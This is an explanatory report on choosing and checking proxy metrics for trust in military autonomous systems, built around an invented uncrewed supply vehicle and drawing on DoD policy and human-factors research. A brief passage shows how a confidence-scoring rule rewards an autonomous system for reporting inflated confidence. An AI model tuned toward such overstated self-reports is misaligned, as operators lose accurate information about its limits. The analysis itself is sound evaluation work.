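# Measuring trust in military autonomous systems: choosing, using and checking proxy metrics

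## What trust in an autonomous system means and why it is hard to measure

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions toward a goal without continuous human control. Armed forces want such machines for work that is dangerous, dull or too fast for people. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, lists uses that include collecting intelligence, cleaning up contaminated ground and clearing explosives from routes; other systems carry weapons. Before deploying a system, commanders and testers want to know how far soldiers can trust it. No instrument measures this directly, so engineers use proxy metrics, which are observable quantities that stand in for trust, such as completed missions, answers to a questionnaire or the number of times an operator took over the controls.

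How good a proxy metric is depends on what it stands for, and the word "trust" is used loosely. In ordinary speech it can mean a soldier's state of mind, the quality of the machine or the act of using it. Researchers also define it in many ways. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a paper for military testers, reports more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

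### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Suppose a brigade owns an uncrewed supply vehicle (the case and figures are invented). It carries water, batteries and ammunition six kilometres from a depot to a forward platoon and picks its own route. It arrives on 19 of 20 runs on dry tracks in daylight, but on 11 of 20 on mud at night with the enemy jamming its radio.

Trustworthiness is an attribute of the system, namely how well it does what a given user needs under given conditions. The two arrival rates are a rough measure of it. Trust is a person's willingness to let the system work toward some of their goals when it might fail. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving a task to the system or accepting its output. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness.

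A platoon sergeant has twice dragged an autonomous vehicle out of a ditch, and he does not trust it after dark. One wet night the platoon runs short of ammunition. Enemy drones are watching the road, so no driver may use it, and the sergeant calls for the vehicle. He relies on it entirely despite his low trust, and the usage log records the mission just as it would if he had complete faith in the vehicle. His low trust is also well calibrated, since the vehicle fails almost half the time on nights like that.

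The log can mislead because the sergeant's decision to send the vehicle depends on the alternative as well as on how much he trusts it. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 points to the platoon and losing the vehicle subtracts 4. If the chance of arrival is p, a run is worth 10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4. When the only alternative is no delivery, worth 0, he should send the vehicle if p is above 0.29. When a crewed truck could make the trip for a net value of 7, after allowing for the danger to its driver, p has to be above 0.79. If he estimates p at 0.55, he should send the vehicle in the first case but not in the second, even though his opinion of it is the same in both.

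People do behave like this outside invented examples. Razin and Alexander note that an interface that floods operators with information can push them to rely on the system because they have no attention left for anything else. They also cite experiments by Holbrook and colleagues in which robots guided people out of buildings during simulated but believable emergencies. People followed robots they had already seen make mistakes that would have caused serious injuries or deaths in a real emergency. Razin and Alexander cite this work in one place to show that trust, once formed, outlasts obvious failure, and in another to show that people under stress will follow a machine they do not trust. Both readings fit the behaviour, so an observer who records only who followed the robot cannot choose between them.

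### Two definitions and three kinds of trust

Many engineers start from the definition in John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of trust in automation. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Razin and Alexander's definition emphasizes power. They define trust as a state that the trusting person brings about, in which the other party gains power over some of that person's goals. These are goals the person believes they "could not have accomplished better on their own".

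Unlike a definition based only on attitude, this second one reflects that trusting a machine means giving up some control over an outcome. Read literally, though, it implies that the sergeant trusts the vehicle, because he handed over power and believed he could not do better himself. That cannot be what a tester wants to find out. A tester can avoid this problem by separating the willingness to hand over power from the act, and asking what a person would leave to the system if they had a workable alternative. By that test, the sergeant's trust is low, even though he handed over power that night.

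Trust also has different grounds. Razin and Alexander see growing agreement in the literature on three kinds:

- Capability trust is the expectation that the system is competent to do the task. The sergeant asks whether the vehicle can cross the ford with a full load.
- Structural trust is the expectation that it will keep to the norms, laws and ethics that the person holds to. Will it stay inside the lane that the engineers have cleared of mines, and will it stop for a civilian on the track?
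- Affective trust is the expectation that it supports the goal which the person has entrusted to it. If the software turns back at the first sign of danger because its makers cared more about saving the vehicle than about the delivery, the platoon has reason to withhold this kind.

Affective trust in a truck sounds odd. Razin and Alexander partly answer this objection by saying that any understanding of the mission a machine shares with its user is as much its creator's as its own. A soldier who doubts the vehicle's priorities is then, reasonably, doubting the people who set them. An arrival rate is evidence about capability trust but reveals almost nothing about the other two kinds, because a vehicle that always arrives may still have driven through people's gardens to get there.

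### What over-trust and under-trust cost

A person over-trusts a system when they trust it more than its trustworthiness warrants, and under-trusts it when they trust it less than that. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies on autonomous weapons, describes how people behave in each case. People who over-trust a system accept its decisions even when those are unjust, while people who under-trust it constantly monitor and override it.

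In combat, over-trust leads people to skip checks that could have prevented harm. A platoon might plan its night around an ammunition delivery by an autonomous vehicle that ends up in a ditch. With a weapon, over-trust can kill allies, as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. Under-trust leads soldiers to drive down a watched road that the vehicle could have covered, or to carry the load on their backs. An operator who watches the machine constantly gets none of the relief it was bought to provide, and Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that under-trust often adds to the operator's workload. Under-trust is also harder to notice, because over-trust tends to end in an accident and an inquiry, while nobody reports a run that the vehicle could have made.

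It is not clear whether too little trust or too much is more common. Krause judged in 2021 that trust in autonomous systems among the armed forces was underdeveloped, but added that the evidence was thin. Razin and Alexander point to research that finds the opposite among the general public, at least at first. Most people are not experts and assume that a device will work as advertised until it does not. They also warn that contractors have an interest in as much trust as possible, whereas a tester should want trust that matches what the machine can do. A campaign to "build trust" in a new system may therefore help or harm, depending on how much the unit already trusts it.

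Trust also has to be calibrated for each condition. Suppose the supply vehicle arrives on 95% of runs on dry tracks by day and 55% of runs in mud at night, with half the runs in each condition. An operator who expects it to arrive 75% of the time, whatever the conditions, is right on average, but he under-trusts it by 20 points on dry tracks by day and over-trusts it by 20 points in mud at night. He would still appear perfectly calibrated in a survey that asked only one general question.

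### Trust as a relation

Trust is a relation between a person, a system and a task. Engineers sometimes list it as a property of the system, like range or payload, but this shorthand leaves out most of what a reader of the figure needs. A vehicle's payload of 300 kilograms is the same for a depot officer and a sergeant, but their trust in the vehicle differs because the officer has only ever watched it leave on dry mornings. A full statement of trust might be that the drivers of one company, after two weeks of training, are willing to let this version of the software carry ammunition over dry tracks by day. If the company, the software, the cargo or the weather changes, the statement may no longer hold.

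Trustworthiness is an attribute of the machine, but it is also relative. According to Razin and Alexander, it depends on the user's goals, the environment, the constraints and the level of risk. They give the example of a system that is 93% accurate at something the operator doesn't need. Such a system is unsuitable for that operator's task despite its accuracy. People also require different levels of trustworthiness, so what persuades a commander to use a system may not persuade a regulator to approve it.

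Trust is also hard to measure because it changes for reasons that have little to do with the machine's performance. It depends on reputation, training and how closely a system resembles others the person has used. Razin and Alexander describe "contagion", in which the failure of one function lowers trust in other parts of the system, whether or not they are connected. Citing Lee and See, they report that users do not come to trust a system that performs below a threshold of between 70% and 85%, depending on the task. Yet trust that has already formed can survive clear evidence against it. Two soldiers who have the same vehicle and see the same recent record may therefore trust it to quite different degrees, because one first used it when it was performing well and the other when it was performing badly. A single measurement records their trust at only one point in that history.

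### What the Pentagon's guidebook separates

Section 3.4 of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats trust as a personal, human feature that varies with many factors, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Effective performance comes first among the things that make a system trustworthy, followed by safety, security, reliability, availability and maintainability. The guidebook adds three requirements particular to autonomous systems: people must be able to understand the system, it must report problems that it cannot handle, and people must be able to control it when the other features fail.

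On this account, testing should sort the conditions of use into those where the system works, those where it is ineffective or unsafe, and those where nobody yet knows. The last group matters most for a machine that will meet weather, terrain and enemy tricks that no test range can fully reproduce. For the supply vehicle, dry tracks by day belong in the first group, and muddy tracks at night under jamming belong in the second. Snow belongs in the third until someone has tested the vehicle in it. The guidebook mostly leaves the personal side of trust, meaning differences in experience, education and personality, for military leaders to manage through training and operations, and it covers measuring personal trust only in some cases.

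This division of labour is practical because it gives test engineers something they can be held to and stops a program office from offering a favourable user survey as proof that the machine works. The division is imperfect, however, because one of the listed features of the machine, whether people can understand it, depends on who those people are. Trustworthiness can also be measured more objectively than trust, but not necessarily more easily. Razin and Alexander call it simpler than trust in concept but often harder to measure in practice, because measuring it may require sensors inside the machine and access to its code, while measuring trust can require only a survey.

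### Whether a number can stand for trust

Some researchers doubt that measurement captures the kind of trust that matters. In a 2018 article on trusting autonomous weapons, Heather Roff and David Danks distinguished two kinds of trust. The first rests on a record of predictable behaviour and suits any tool. The second is the trust people place in one another, which rests on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. They argued that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war for the first kind, so soldiers would need the second. A failure rate from a test range cannot establish that second kind of trust. Cools and Maathuis present the choice as binary, in that a person who regards the weapon as a mere tool can settle for reliability and predictability, while a person who regards it as a moral agent must require more.

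Hepworth and colleagues reach a related conclusion from military doctrine. Most Western armies say they follow mission command, under which a commander sets the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Following an earlier analysis by Bunker, the paper assesses whether each principle of mission command can apply to a machine. It answers yes for competence and risk acceptance, "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative, and no for mutual trust. A commander may come to have confidence in a machine's behaviour, but mutual trust needs shared experience and common belief on both sides, and the machine does not reciprocate.

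The point about mutual trust is sound, and it means that no score should be treated as a measure of the bond between a commander and a human subordinate. But it doesn't rule out measuring one-way confidence, which is what a commander needs when deciding whether to send the supply vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues themselves describe trust as calibrating over time with a system's performance, reliability and predictability, which would make little sense if nobody could observe it.

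Roff and Danks's argument is more fundamental because it concerns what test results are worth once conditions change. Experiments can answer part of it. A tester who wants to know the vehicle's "values" can put a dummy casualty on the track, see whether the vehicle stops, goes around or drives on, and repeat the test with a heavier load or a later deadline. Structural trust then rests on observed behavior and needs no theory of the machine's mind. But testers cannot stage every situation, and the enemy will look for the ones they missed. A record of behavior supports trust under the conditions that produced it, and that support weakens as conditions become less similar. This limit applies to every proxy metric, for both armed and unarmed systems.

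Razin and Alexander answer the doubters by pointing to the existing surveys and behavioural measures, and to the harm that can follow when nobody measures trust. The second argument is stronger, because the existence of 60 scales does not prove that any of them measures the right thing. Somebody will decide whether to send the vehicle tonight, and without measurements they will rely on its reputation, the maker's brochure or the last run they remember. A partial measurement is better than these, provided that its users know what it covers. A sergeant can use an arrival rate labelled "dry tracks, daylight", but labelling the same rate "trust: 95%" would hide those conditions and could get someone killed.

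### Why institutions ask for measurement

American policy pushes testers to use numbers but specifies few. The main text on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 and the department has since updated (Congressional Research Service, 2026). According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the 2023 version requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with realistic testing in between. It also calls for monitoring, so that the system is tested again whenever changes to its design or environment leave less than "sufficient confidence" that it will avoid unintended engagements. The quoted passages do not specify how much confidence is sufficient. The directive covers weapons, so it would not apply to the supply vehicle, but the guidebook recommends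 its principles for all autonomous systems.

The directive is under revision. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) traces the revision order to a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, and asks what will protect troops if the new text shortens testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. No new version has been widely reported since, so the 2023 text is still the one to work from in late October 2026. Pressure to delegate more is growing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 which says that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

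A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, and a 2022 strategy turned them into a plan. Under one tenet, "warfighter trust", the department is to provide training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. Razin and Alexander report that the strategy's desired end state is trust from warfighters, leaders and the American people, which the department expects to follow once systems meet its ethical principles. They give reason to doubt that expectation, finding that trustworthiness alone does not guarantee trust, let alone calibrated trust.

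Practice lags behind the policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, surveyed ten officials who work on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a program with no plan to monitor its system after deployment will be unable to tell whether the trust it measured beforehand is still deserved.

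## Choosing what to measure

A plan to monitor trust must specify what to record, and the easiest things to record are often not the most useful. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, reviewed large experiments from their own laboratory at MIT in which people supervised autonomous machines. The laboratory had measured mission results and reaction times fairly consistently, but had neglected how operators divided their attention and how well people and machines worked together. It had also gathered many correlated metrics, so the extra ones took resources to collect but added little information. Pina and colleagues concluded that researchers, themselves included, tend to choose popular metrics that are easy to gather, without a clear idea of what they measure.

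A tester can avoid this by settling the question before choosing a metric. The first step is to write down whose trust matters and for what decision. The tester then lists the visible effects that trust would have and picks a few of them to measure.

### The trust specification

A trust specification is a short written statement of who trusts the system, with which function, under what operating conditions, and which decision the measurement will inform. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) similarly ask for a specification that defines trustworthy behaviour for the machine before anyone tries to verify it.

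Choosing a measure starts with identifying whose trust is in question, because people need different things from the same machine. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, distinguishes a commander, who needs enough justified confidence to authorize the system in a given context, from an operator, who needs to rely on it appropriately. Test results can give the commander much of that confidence, but the operator's reliance also depends on the interface, training and familiarity. A tester has to decide whether the machine is safe enough to run on a range with people around it. A soldier who shares a track with the vehicle has no screen and perhaps no training, and relies on it not to hit him. Evidence that persuades one of these people may be irrelevant to another. Tate recalls that when American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicized that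 the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. The public might reasonably have taken this into account, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

"The vehicle" is too broad a description of what an operator trusts, because the operator may trust a supply vehicle to hold the track but not to notice a man lying across it. Johnson's (2016) Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Using a functional architecture to identify human-automation trust needs and design requirements*, broke down the mission of an uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft into functions and analysed them for trust needs. The aircraft flies without a continuous link to its operators, much like a supply vehicle under jamming.

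The decision that a measurement informs determines how much evidence is enough. Tate points out that the confidence required depends on the potential risks and benefits, and that permitting a system to run on a test range requires different evidence from certifying it for the field. A measurement isn't worth taking if no possible result would change what anyone does.

Suppose the brigade wants to use its supply vehicle at night (all the figures are invented). An operator at the depot supervises it by radio over the six kilometres to the forward platoon. A run takes 50 minutes, and hills and jamming cut the link for up to a quarter of that time. When something blocks the route, the vehicle proposes a change, which the operator accepts or rejects. If the link is down, it changes route by itself as long as it can stay inside the lane that engineers have cleared of mines. Otherwise it stops and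 waits. The trust specification could read:

- Who trusts: the six operators in the transport platoon, after two weeks of training.
- Function entrusted: driving up to 300 kilograms of supplies to the forward position and choosing a route within the cleared lane, using the current software. People load the vehicle, decide when to send it, and can stop it while the link is up.
- Operating conditions: darkness, dirt tracks, no snow, enemy drones overhead, and a link that fails for up to a quarter of the run. Testers report dry ground and mud separately.
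- Decision: whether the company commander gives the night deliveries to the vehicle for the next month or keeps crewed trucks on them.
- Evidence required: 90% confidence that at least 80% of runs arrive, and a record showing that operators reject most of the route changes that would have stranded the vehicle.

The 80% is the earlier break-even chance of 0.79 against a crewed truck, rounded up. The requirement about operators reflects Tate's definition of a trustworthy system as one that dependably does what it should, avoids doing what it shouldn't, and is used correctly by the people it is meant to work with. Tate cites AI tools for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice raised costs without improving detection. A vehicle that drives well could fail in the same way if its operators approve every bad detour. The sergeant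 waiting for the ammunition and the soldiers on the track need their own specifications.

### Listing what trust would change

The next step is to list the observable consequences of a machine being trustworthy and of a person trusting it. Chance and colleagues give eight categories that can prompt ideas about the machine: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability", meaning how easily others can verify and understand the system. For the person, *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes three sources of evidence: bodily signals such as brain activity, behaviour such as following the machine's advice, and surveys. MITRE's *ELATE* (2024) lists exploratory questions about trust in AI and recommends putting them to a group that includes both technical and operational people.

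Lists like these contain what researchers have already thought of, but soldiers who work with a machine may notice other signs. Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy (OPTIMA) is a Pentagon initiative to deliver trusted autonomy for "complex, contested missions" (Purdue University, *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research & Technology*, 2022). More than 120 experts brainstormed baseline attributes for such autonomy at Purdue's summit (Purdue University, *Purdue ICON hosts Summit on Trusted Autonomy with DoD*). In its agenda, the National Security Innovation Network (NSIN, 2022) asked participants for criteria and metrics to evaluate teams of people and machines, and for ways to measure trust in both directions.

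The following year Rigsbee, Basantis and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Trust*, outlined a human-centred approach to finding metrics of operational trust. The method starts with the people who live and work around the system. *Designing for Trust* draws on research into brainstorming, brainwriting, design synthesis and abductive reasoning. For the supply vehicle, a test team could combine these techniques as follows:

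1. Gather operators, drivers, mechanics and soldiers from the forward platoon, and ask when they would leave the vehicle alone and when they would step in.
2. Have each person write down ideas in silence before anyone speaks, which is brainwriting. In open discussion people lose ideas while they wait for their turn, and a private may not want to contradict a captain.
3. Sort the notes into themes, which is the synthesis. One pile might hold complaints that the vehicle turns off the track without giving a reason.
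4. Look for the explanation that would best account for each theme, which is abductive reasoning. If soldiers say they walk 200 metres out to meet the vehicle, perhaps they don't trust it near their trench.
5. Turn the explanation into something observable, such as how far out the soldiers go, and check whether it changes when their trust does.

An engineer at a desk would probably not think of that walk. But the explanation is still a guess, because the soldiers may go out only to carry the load by a safer path. *Designing for Trust* claims only to begin identifying and developing metrics, and a workshop can't validate the ones it produces. Workshops are also better at finding under-trust than over-trust, because people remember a machine that annoyed them more readily than a check they stopped making. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Real-Time Trust/Distrust Metric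 Using Interactive Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*, start from the structure of the task instead, so the result depends less on what users recall.

### Finding the risks before there are users

Workshops work best after people have used the machine, but by then much of its design is fixed. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose "left shifting" the analysis, which means moving it earlier in development. They would look for failures in how people and the machine interact while the system exists only as a diagram.

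Their method has five steps. Analysts draw the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes, mark every point where one passes something to the other, apply general categories of failure to each point, adapt those categories to the system, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Each lane follows an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), and the two loops may run at very different speeds.

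To find possible failures, analysts look at each exchange in two ways. They ask whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, or misuses, abuses or ignores it. They also ask six questions about the output:

- How often is it acceptable?
- Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input give the same result?
- Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
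- Does the system handle and report uncertainty?
- Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the conditions it was designed for?

Larwood and colleagues try this on an invented air traffic system in which an AI recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. One failure is a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. If this keeps happening, the controller may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it. They trace the failure back to two possible causes. The data may come from the edge of the conditions the system was designed for, or the recommended landing order may keep changing in response to small changes in the input. Their suggested remedies include monitoring controllers for unusual patterns of acceptance.

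The supply vehicle and its operator have a similar exchange when the vehicle proposes a new route. If its estimate of the water level keeps changing, it may propose the north ford, then the south ford, then the north one again. A tired operator could start to accept or reject every proposal. An analyst who notices this at the design stage can have the designers make the vehicle log each proposal, the reason for it and the operator's answer. Adding that log after delivery could mean reopening the contract.

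The framework gives a tester an early list of places to measure, but it doesn't estimate how likely each failure is. Larwood and colleagues leave the tracing step to the analyst's judgement. Their example is illustrative, so it can't show that the method finds failures other methods would miss.

### Six criteria for selection

By this stage the tester may have thirty candidate metrics and need perhaps four. *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, by Donmez, Pina and Cummings, provides many of the criteria for choosing, including validity, sensitivity, cost and how much disturbance measuring causes. In field use, it also matters whether the result arrives in time and whether people can manipulate it.

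Validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property it is said to measure. A metric can fail by responding to a related property. For example, sweat on the skin has been proposed as a sign of workload, but it also rises with stress. Self-reports can fail because, as Donmez and colleagues point out, people rating their own awareness of a situation can't report what they don't know they missed. In a study they cite, about half the participants based their ratings on how much information they had attended to, and the rest on how much they thought they had overlooked. Lau and Boring treat reliability, meaning consistent results, as a precondition of validity. If two operators trust the vehicle equally but interpret a question differently, the gap between their scores doesn't reflect a difference in trust.

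Sensitivity is how much a metric changes when the property it measures changes. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right (2017)*, a survey of research on how machines can give their users assurance, describes an experiment in which a system's reliability affected the outcome but had no measurable effect on pilots' self-reported trust. In another experiment, people searched a building with a robot and could switch it between manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The time they left the robot in each mode changed with its reliability. This contrast is a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire alone, although the tasks differed, so it doesn't prove that behaviour is always the more sensitive measure.

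Counting rare events also makes a metric insensitive. Suppose the vehicle's true arrival rate falls from 95% to 85%. The worse vehicle would still have more than a one-in-six chance of arriving at least 19 times in 20 runs. A commander who looked only at that result would see no decline.

The metric also has to be available when the decision is made. A questionnaire after the run can inform the next day's plan but can't help an operator who has 30 seconds to judge a detour. Logs stored on the vehicle are lost if it doesn't return, so the surviving data come mostly from successful runs.

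Collecting and analysing data takes time, and sensors cost money. Extra metrics also make false alarms more likely. If a tester checks ten independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a change when nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Donmez and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest set of metrics that can answer the question.

Disturbance matters because measuring can change the task. A head-worn eye tracker may be uncomfortable enough to affect how the operator responds. Some awareness tests stop a simulation, blank the screens and question the operator, which interrupts the work under study and can spoil other measurements in the same session. These tests can't be used during a real supply run under enemy drones, because the run can't be paused.

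Resistance to gaming is how hard it is to improve a metric without improving what it is meant to measure. An operator who hears that takeovers count against the program can make fewer of them without trusting the system any more than before.

The three main kinds of evidence have different strengths:

| Criterion | System measures | Questionnaires | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Direct evidence of trustworthiness, little about trust | Ask about trust itself, but people read questions differently | Shows reliance, which also depends on alternatives and workload |
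| Sensitivity | Good for frequent events, poor for rare failures | Can miss a change in reliability | Good when the operator has a real choice |
| Availability | During the run if the link holds | Usually after the run | During the run if the link holds |
| Cost | High to set up, low per run | A few minutes per person | Low for logs, higher if experts judge each choice |
| Disturbance | Usually none | Low after a run, high during one | None if software records it |
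| Resistance to gaming | Fair, but testers can pick easy routes | Weak, since people can give the expected answer | Fair until people know what counts |

In *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, Donmez and Cummings give a formula for such judgements. The tester gives each criterion a weight W and gives each metric a score M on that criterion. The metric's net value is the sum of W × M over the benefits minus the same sum over the drawbacks. For example, the benefits might be validity and sensitivity, with invented weights of 0.9 and 0.7, and the drawbacks cost and disturbance, with invented weights of 0.5 and 0.8. A questionnaire that scores 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 on these four criteria has a net value of 0.82 − 0.21 = 0.61. An eye tracker that scores 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 has a net value of 0.92 − 0.91 = 0.01.

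Numerical weights are no more objective than the opinions behind them. Donmez and Cummings had 31 human-factors practitioners choose workload metrics for a hypothetical experiment, then gave them two tools for setting the weights. Most rated the criteria as very useful, but most had already chosen what the tools then suggested. Donmez and Cummings concluded that the real value of such a tool may be to remind people what to consider. In a military program, written weights may also help by letting an outsider see why the team dropped a metric.

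### Four proxies for the supply vehicle

For the night deliveries, the test team chooses completed runs, interventions per run, a short questionnaire, and acceptance of the vehicle's route changes.

Completed runs are the measure most relevant to the commander's decision. The team has to define "completed" beforehand, for example as delivering a usable load to the forward position within 90 minutes with nobody hurt. It should also record the nights when an operator considered a run and decided against it. If operators send the vehicle only in good weather, the completion rate will make it look more reliable than it is.

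Interventions are the operator's takeovers, overrides and corrections. Counting them captures work that a count of completed runs misses because, as Donmez and colleagues note, people can adapt to a poor design and still finish the mission. However, an operator can't intervene while the link is down. An operator who intervenes four times in a run with a perfect link would, with the same habits, intervene about three times if the link were down for a quarter of the run. The count falls although the vehicle drives no better, so the team should also report interventions per hour of working link.

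Operators fill in a two-minute questionnaire after each run. One question is whether they would have sent the vehicle if a crewed truck had been free, which separates trust from a lack of alternatives. The questionnaire is the only one of the four proxies in which operators report their state of mind.

Acceptance of route changes is the share of proposals that the operator approves while the link is up. Changes the vehicle makes by itself during an outage don't count, because the operator couldn't approve or reject them. A high acceptance rate is not necessarily good. Suppose the vehicle proposes 60 changes, and engineers later judge 48 sound and 12 bad. One operator accepts all 60. Another accepts 46 of the sound ones and 3 of the bad ones, a rate of 82%. Her rate is lower but her reliance is much better calibrated, so the team needs the engineers' verdicts as well as the rate.

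Pina and colleagues suggest taking at least one metric from each of five classes: mission effectiveness, the machine's behaviour, the person's behaviour, the mental and physical states that precede that behaviour, and collaboration. None of the four proxies measures workload or fatigue, so they leave a gap in the class of mental and physical states. The team can accept this gap while each operator watches one vehicle for 50 minutes. If the commander asks one operator to watch three vehicles, the team should add a measure of workload, because overload, like trust, can raise the acceptance rate.

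## Measuring how trustworthy the system is

Of the four proxies for the supply vehicle, completed runs mainly reflect how well the machine performs, while interventions reflect both the machine and its operator. Neither shows why a run succeeded or whether the next one will. Test teams therefore also measure how well the machine handles jamming and weather, how predictable it is, and how well it recognizes its own limits. They must also work out how many runs they need to support a claim, which is often more than people expect. All figures for the supply vehicle are invented.

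### Success, failure and intervention rates

The success rate counts all successes equally. For the supply vehicle, it is the share of runs completed, so a completed run on which the vehicle passed half a metre from a sleeping soldier counts the same as one on which it kept its distance. Testers can capture some of these differences by recording margins, such as the closest approach to a person or the minutes left before the 90-minute deadline. A shrinking margin can reveal a problem before any run fails.

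Mean time between failures is the number of operating hours divided by the number of failures. Testers can use it to estimate the chance that a system will finish a task. If failures occur at a constant rate and the mean is M hours, the chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−t/M). With a mean of 20 hours, the vehicle should finish a 50-minute run 96% of the time.

The assumption of a constant failure rate is the weak point. Suppose the vehicle fails five times in 100 hours, which gives the mean of 20 hours, but all five failures happen during ten hours on mud. On mud the mean is 2 hours, and the chance of finishing a run is only 66%. A team could also raise the overall mean by driving more hours on easy ground.

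The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests tracking major failures, minor failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions. These should be counted separately, so that a flat tyre isn't given the same weight as a wrong turn into a minefield.

Testers can count interventions per hour or per kilometre, and a change in the vehicle's speed can alter one rate but not the other. Suppose operators intervene twice on each six-kilometre run, and a software update cuts the running time from 50 minutes to 25. If they still intervene twice, the rate per kilometre stays the same but the rate per hour doubles from 2.4 to 4.8. The rate per kilometre is suited to questions about deliveries, and the rate per hour to questions about the operator's workload. Neither rate shows whether the vehicle needed the help. Engineers can check this by restarting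 a simulation from the moment of each intervention to see what the vehicle would have done without it.

### Harsh conditions and predictability

An average over all conditions poorly predicts how a system will perform on a night with jamming and rain, so testers measure performance in those conditions separately. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023), which covers small drones, reports separate tests of reaction to radio interference, obstacle avoidance and navigation through confined spaces. Separate tests help engineers find the cause of a failure, but they can miss failures that occur only when two problems combine. For example, a vehicle may cope with a lost link or a flooded ford, but not both at once.

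Jamming also differs from weather because an enemy chooses it and can adapt it to the vehicle's software. In a risk analysis of AI, the European Defence Agency warns that adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) can compromise a model's reliability, and that assessing robustness requires a clear understanding of these vulnerabilities. A test against one known jammer measures performance only against that jammer. To learn more, the brigade can give a few of its own electronic warfare specialists a week to stop the vehicle by any means they like. Each success identifies a weakness, but the successes won't yield a failure rate for combat, because nobody knows how often an enemy would try the same thing.

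Predictability is how closely the machine's behaviour matches what a person who knows it would expect. One measure is repeatability. Testers put the same fallen tree on the same track ten times and record which way the vehicle goes and how far from the tree it stops. Another is to show operators a situation, ask what the vehicle will do, and compare their answers with what it does. The second measure is closer to what an operator needs, because a vehicle can do the same thing every time for reasons that no operator could guess. A predictable vehicle isn't necessarily competent, since it may drive into the same ditch every night. Predictability can also help an enemy, who can mine a detour that the vehicle always takes.

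### Whether the machine knows its limits

Many autonomous systems estimate their own chance of success. If the supply vehicle reports a 90% chance of arrival before each of 50 runs and arrives on about 45 of them, its confidence is well calibrated, in the same sense as a person's trust. Testers check calibration by grouping runs by reported confidence and comparing that confidence with each group's actual arrival rate.

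*Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), the survey of assurances mentioned earlier, describes a proposal by Aitken for "machine self-confidence". It combines five assessments: whether the machine's model of the world is valid, what outcome it expects, how good its planning algorithm is, whether it has interpreted the user's commands correctly, and how it performed on past missions. These could produce a single value from −1 (a complete lack of confidence) to 1 (complete confidence), with 0 meaning total uncertainty. A single value can hide a serious problem, such as an out-of-date map in a vehicle with an excellent planner. The value also isn't a probability, so testers can't compare 0.6 directly with an arrival rate.

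A scoring rule for confidence can reward overconfidence. The Next Web (2020) describes a metric that scores a right answer as the machine's confidence, c, and a wrong answer as 1 − c. Suppose a vehicle has an 80% chance of arriving. If it reports 80% confidence that it will arrive, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it always reports 100%, its expected score is 0.80. Tuning the software to this metric would therefore make the vehicle overconfident.

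The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. For the same vehicle, the honest report of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, and a claim of 100% has one of 0.20. The Brier score also penalizes a vehicle that is right only on average, like the operator who expected 75% whatever the conditions. With the same arrival rates of 95% and 55%, a constant report of 75% scores 0.19. Reporting 95% or 55% according to the conditions scores 0.15 and also gives the operator information to act on.

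A machine should also recognize situations it can't handle and stop or ask for help. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small off-road vehicle requests a map from a drone when it is too uncertain about the ground ahead. In field trials on hilly, overgrown terrain, the vehicle made eight requests, received six maps, and could resume driving after all six. These counts are evidence that the help worked when it arrived, but they don't include places where the vehicle should have asked for help and drove on instead.

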